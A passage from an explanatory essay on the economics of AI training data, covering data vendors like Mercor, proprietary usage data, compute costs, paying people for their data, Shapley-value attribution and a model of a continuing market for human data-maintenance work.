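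Rivals often buy from the same suppliers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it hopes to add Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A developer that commissions a set of medical questions may own those questions, but the doctors who wrote them can also work for its rivals. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, reports that Chinese developers find bought data poor and usually make their own.

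The companies that use AI hold much of the most specialised data. A bank, for example, owns its records of which loans went wrong and can use them with whichever model it prefers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that businesses can adapt an open model to their own work with a fraction of the resources that leading developers need. Foody runs Mercor, which sells this service. Few businesses seem to be buying it yet, since model developers still provided about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in early 2026. Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030.

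The claim that data gives companies lasting power is most convincing for records of how people use a product. Barber and Denain point out that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. A competitor can't buy those records and would need similar users to produce its own. Even this advantage weakens as coding tools change and as each additional record improves the model less.

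### Computing power and skilled staff

Computing power costs far more than data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its leaders had discussed spending just over $1 billion on practice environments in a year. Computing makes up the vast majority of costs at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*.

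Unlike data, computing power is rival, which makes it the larger barrier for a new developer, although anyone with enough money can rent it. But spending understates the importance of data, because some of the most useful data, such as conversations with a chatbot's users, costs little to collect.

Skilled staff are rival too, but they can leave for a competitor. People told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, and that the main obstacle to growth is managing them and keeping quality high. Meta's deal with Scale illustrates how hard it is to separate data from staff. Meta gained some of Scale's leaders for its AI group, but Scale's data business lost many of its customers. No study has measured how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from each of the three inputs.

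### Should people be paid for their data?

Paying for data raises output most when it brings in data that would not otherwise exist. An engineer, for example, has little reason to spend a week explaining turbine faults for free. Paying for a blog post from 2012 cannot increase the supply of old blog posts, though the prospect of payment may encourage people to keep writing. Publishers have a stronger claim to payment, because readers who get a summary from a chatbot may never visit the site that paid for the reporting.

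Fairness is another argument for paying people for training data. If automation holds down wages while output grows, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model, payment would give the people who provide the data a share of the gains. An hourly wage does this only in part, because the expert receives it once and the developer can use the data for years.

Many suppliers currently receive nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that only 7 of 24 major deals pay the people who created the data. That count overstates the problem, because they list a clear "no" for only about nine deals. In the others, payment is partial or unclear, or the deal, like Salesforce's purchase of a software company, isn't really a sale of anyone's work. Terms vary widely where creators get paid. HarperCollins gives authors half of the $5,000, while journalists at Le Monde, with help from their union, won 25 percent of the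 paper's AI revenue.

### What is one person's contribution worth?

One obvious way to value a person's data is to remove it, retrain the model and measure how much worse the model performs. With a large dataset, the loss is almost always negligible. Suppose a million people supply equal amounts of data and output follows Jones and Tonetti's formula, D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is 0.06. If one person withdraws, output falls by 0.000006 percent. Paying everyone on that basis would distribute 6 percent of output, yet output would fall to zero if they all withdrew together. People who supply data therefore have far more bargaining power as a group than they do individually.

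The method also undervalues contributions that overlap. If two engineers describe the same rare fault, removing either description changes nothing, so the method values both at zero. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, solves this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which people could have joined. If knowing about the fault is worth $100, each engineer gets $50. But the calculation requires the value of every possible combination of contributors. Twenty people form over a million combinations, and in principle the developer would have to train a model on each. Approximations reduce the work, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider exact attribution computationally intractable when a model learns from millions of sources.

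Real contracts use simpler rules, such as a fee per book, an hourly wage or a share of revenue. Equal payments would be tiny for most internet users. If 100 million people had contributed equally to Reddit, each would get 60 cents a year from Google's $60 million annual payment, and sending the money might cost more than that.

### A continuing market for human data

Experts who teach machines might expect the work to run out once the machines have learned. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that it will continue because AI systems need constant maintenance. Laws, software and customers' needs change, so people have to keep updating tests, checking answers and handling exceptions. In their model, this work builds a stock of AI capability that makes the whole economy more productive but loses part of its value every year. The long-run share of workers who do it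 is

s = m × d / [m × d + w × (r + d)]

Here m is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capability, w is the rise from 1 percent more ordinary labour, r is the interest rate and d is the share of capability lost each year. For example, with m at 0.06, w at 0.7 and r at 0.05, s is 6.8 percent if capability loses 30 percent of its value a year and 4.1 percent if it loses 5 percent. If capability never lost value, s would be zero. Ansari and colleagues' own calibration puts s at 5 to 7 percent of all labour.

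That would be an enormous expansion from the $10 billion that developers spent on training data in 2025, which equals about 0.03 percent of American GDP. However, Ansari and colleagues' definition also covers checking and auditing inside ordinary companies.

The argument that AI will need maintenance is sound for subjects that change, such as tax law. It is much less certain that people will do the maintenance, because the model assumes that only human labour can add to capability. If AI systems learned to update their own tests and check their own work, s could fall towards zero even while capability kept losing value.

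In the model, workers also receive the full value of the capability they create. Nonrivalry makes this unlikely, since a company that pays for a better test may be unable to charge everyone who benefits from it. If employers captured only half of this value, s in the example would fall from 6.8 to 3.5 percent. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that companies may invest too little for this reason, but they still describe their result as a lower bound.

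Even in a large market, earnings would be uneven. Ansari and colleagues expect high pay for work that few people have the judgement to do, such as spotting an error in a rare diagnosis. Simple labelling would pay little more than other unskilled work, because developers can hire people for it almost anywhere.
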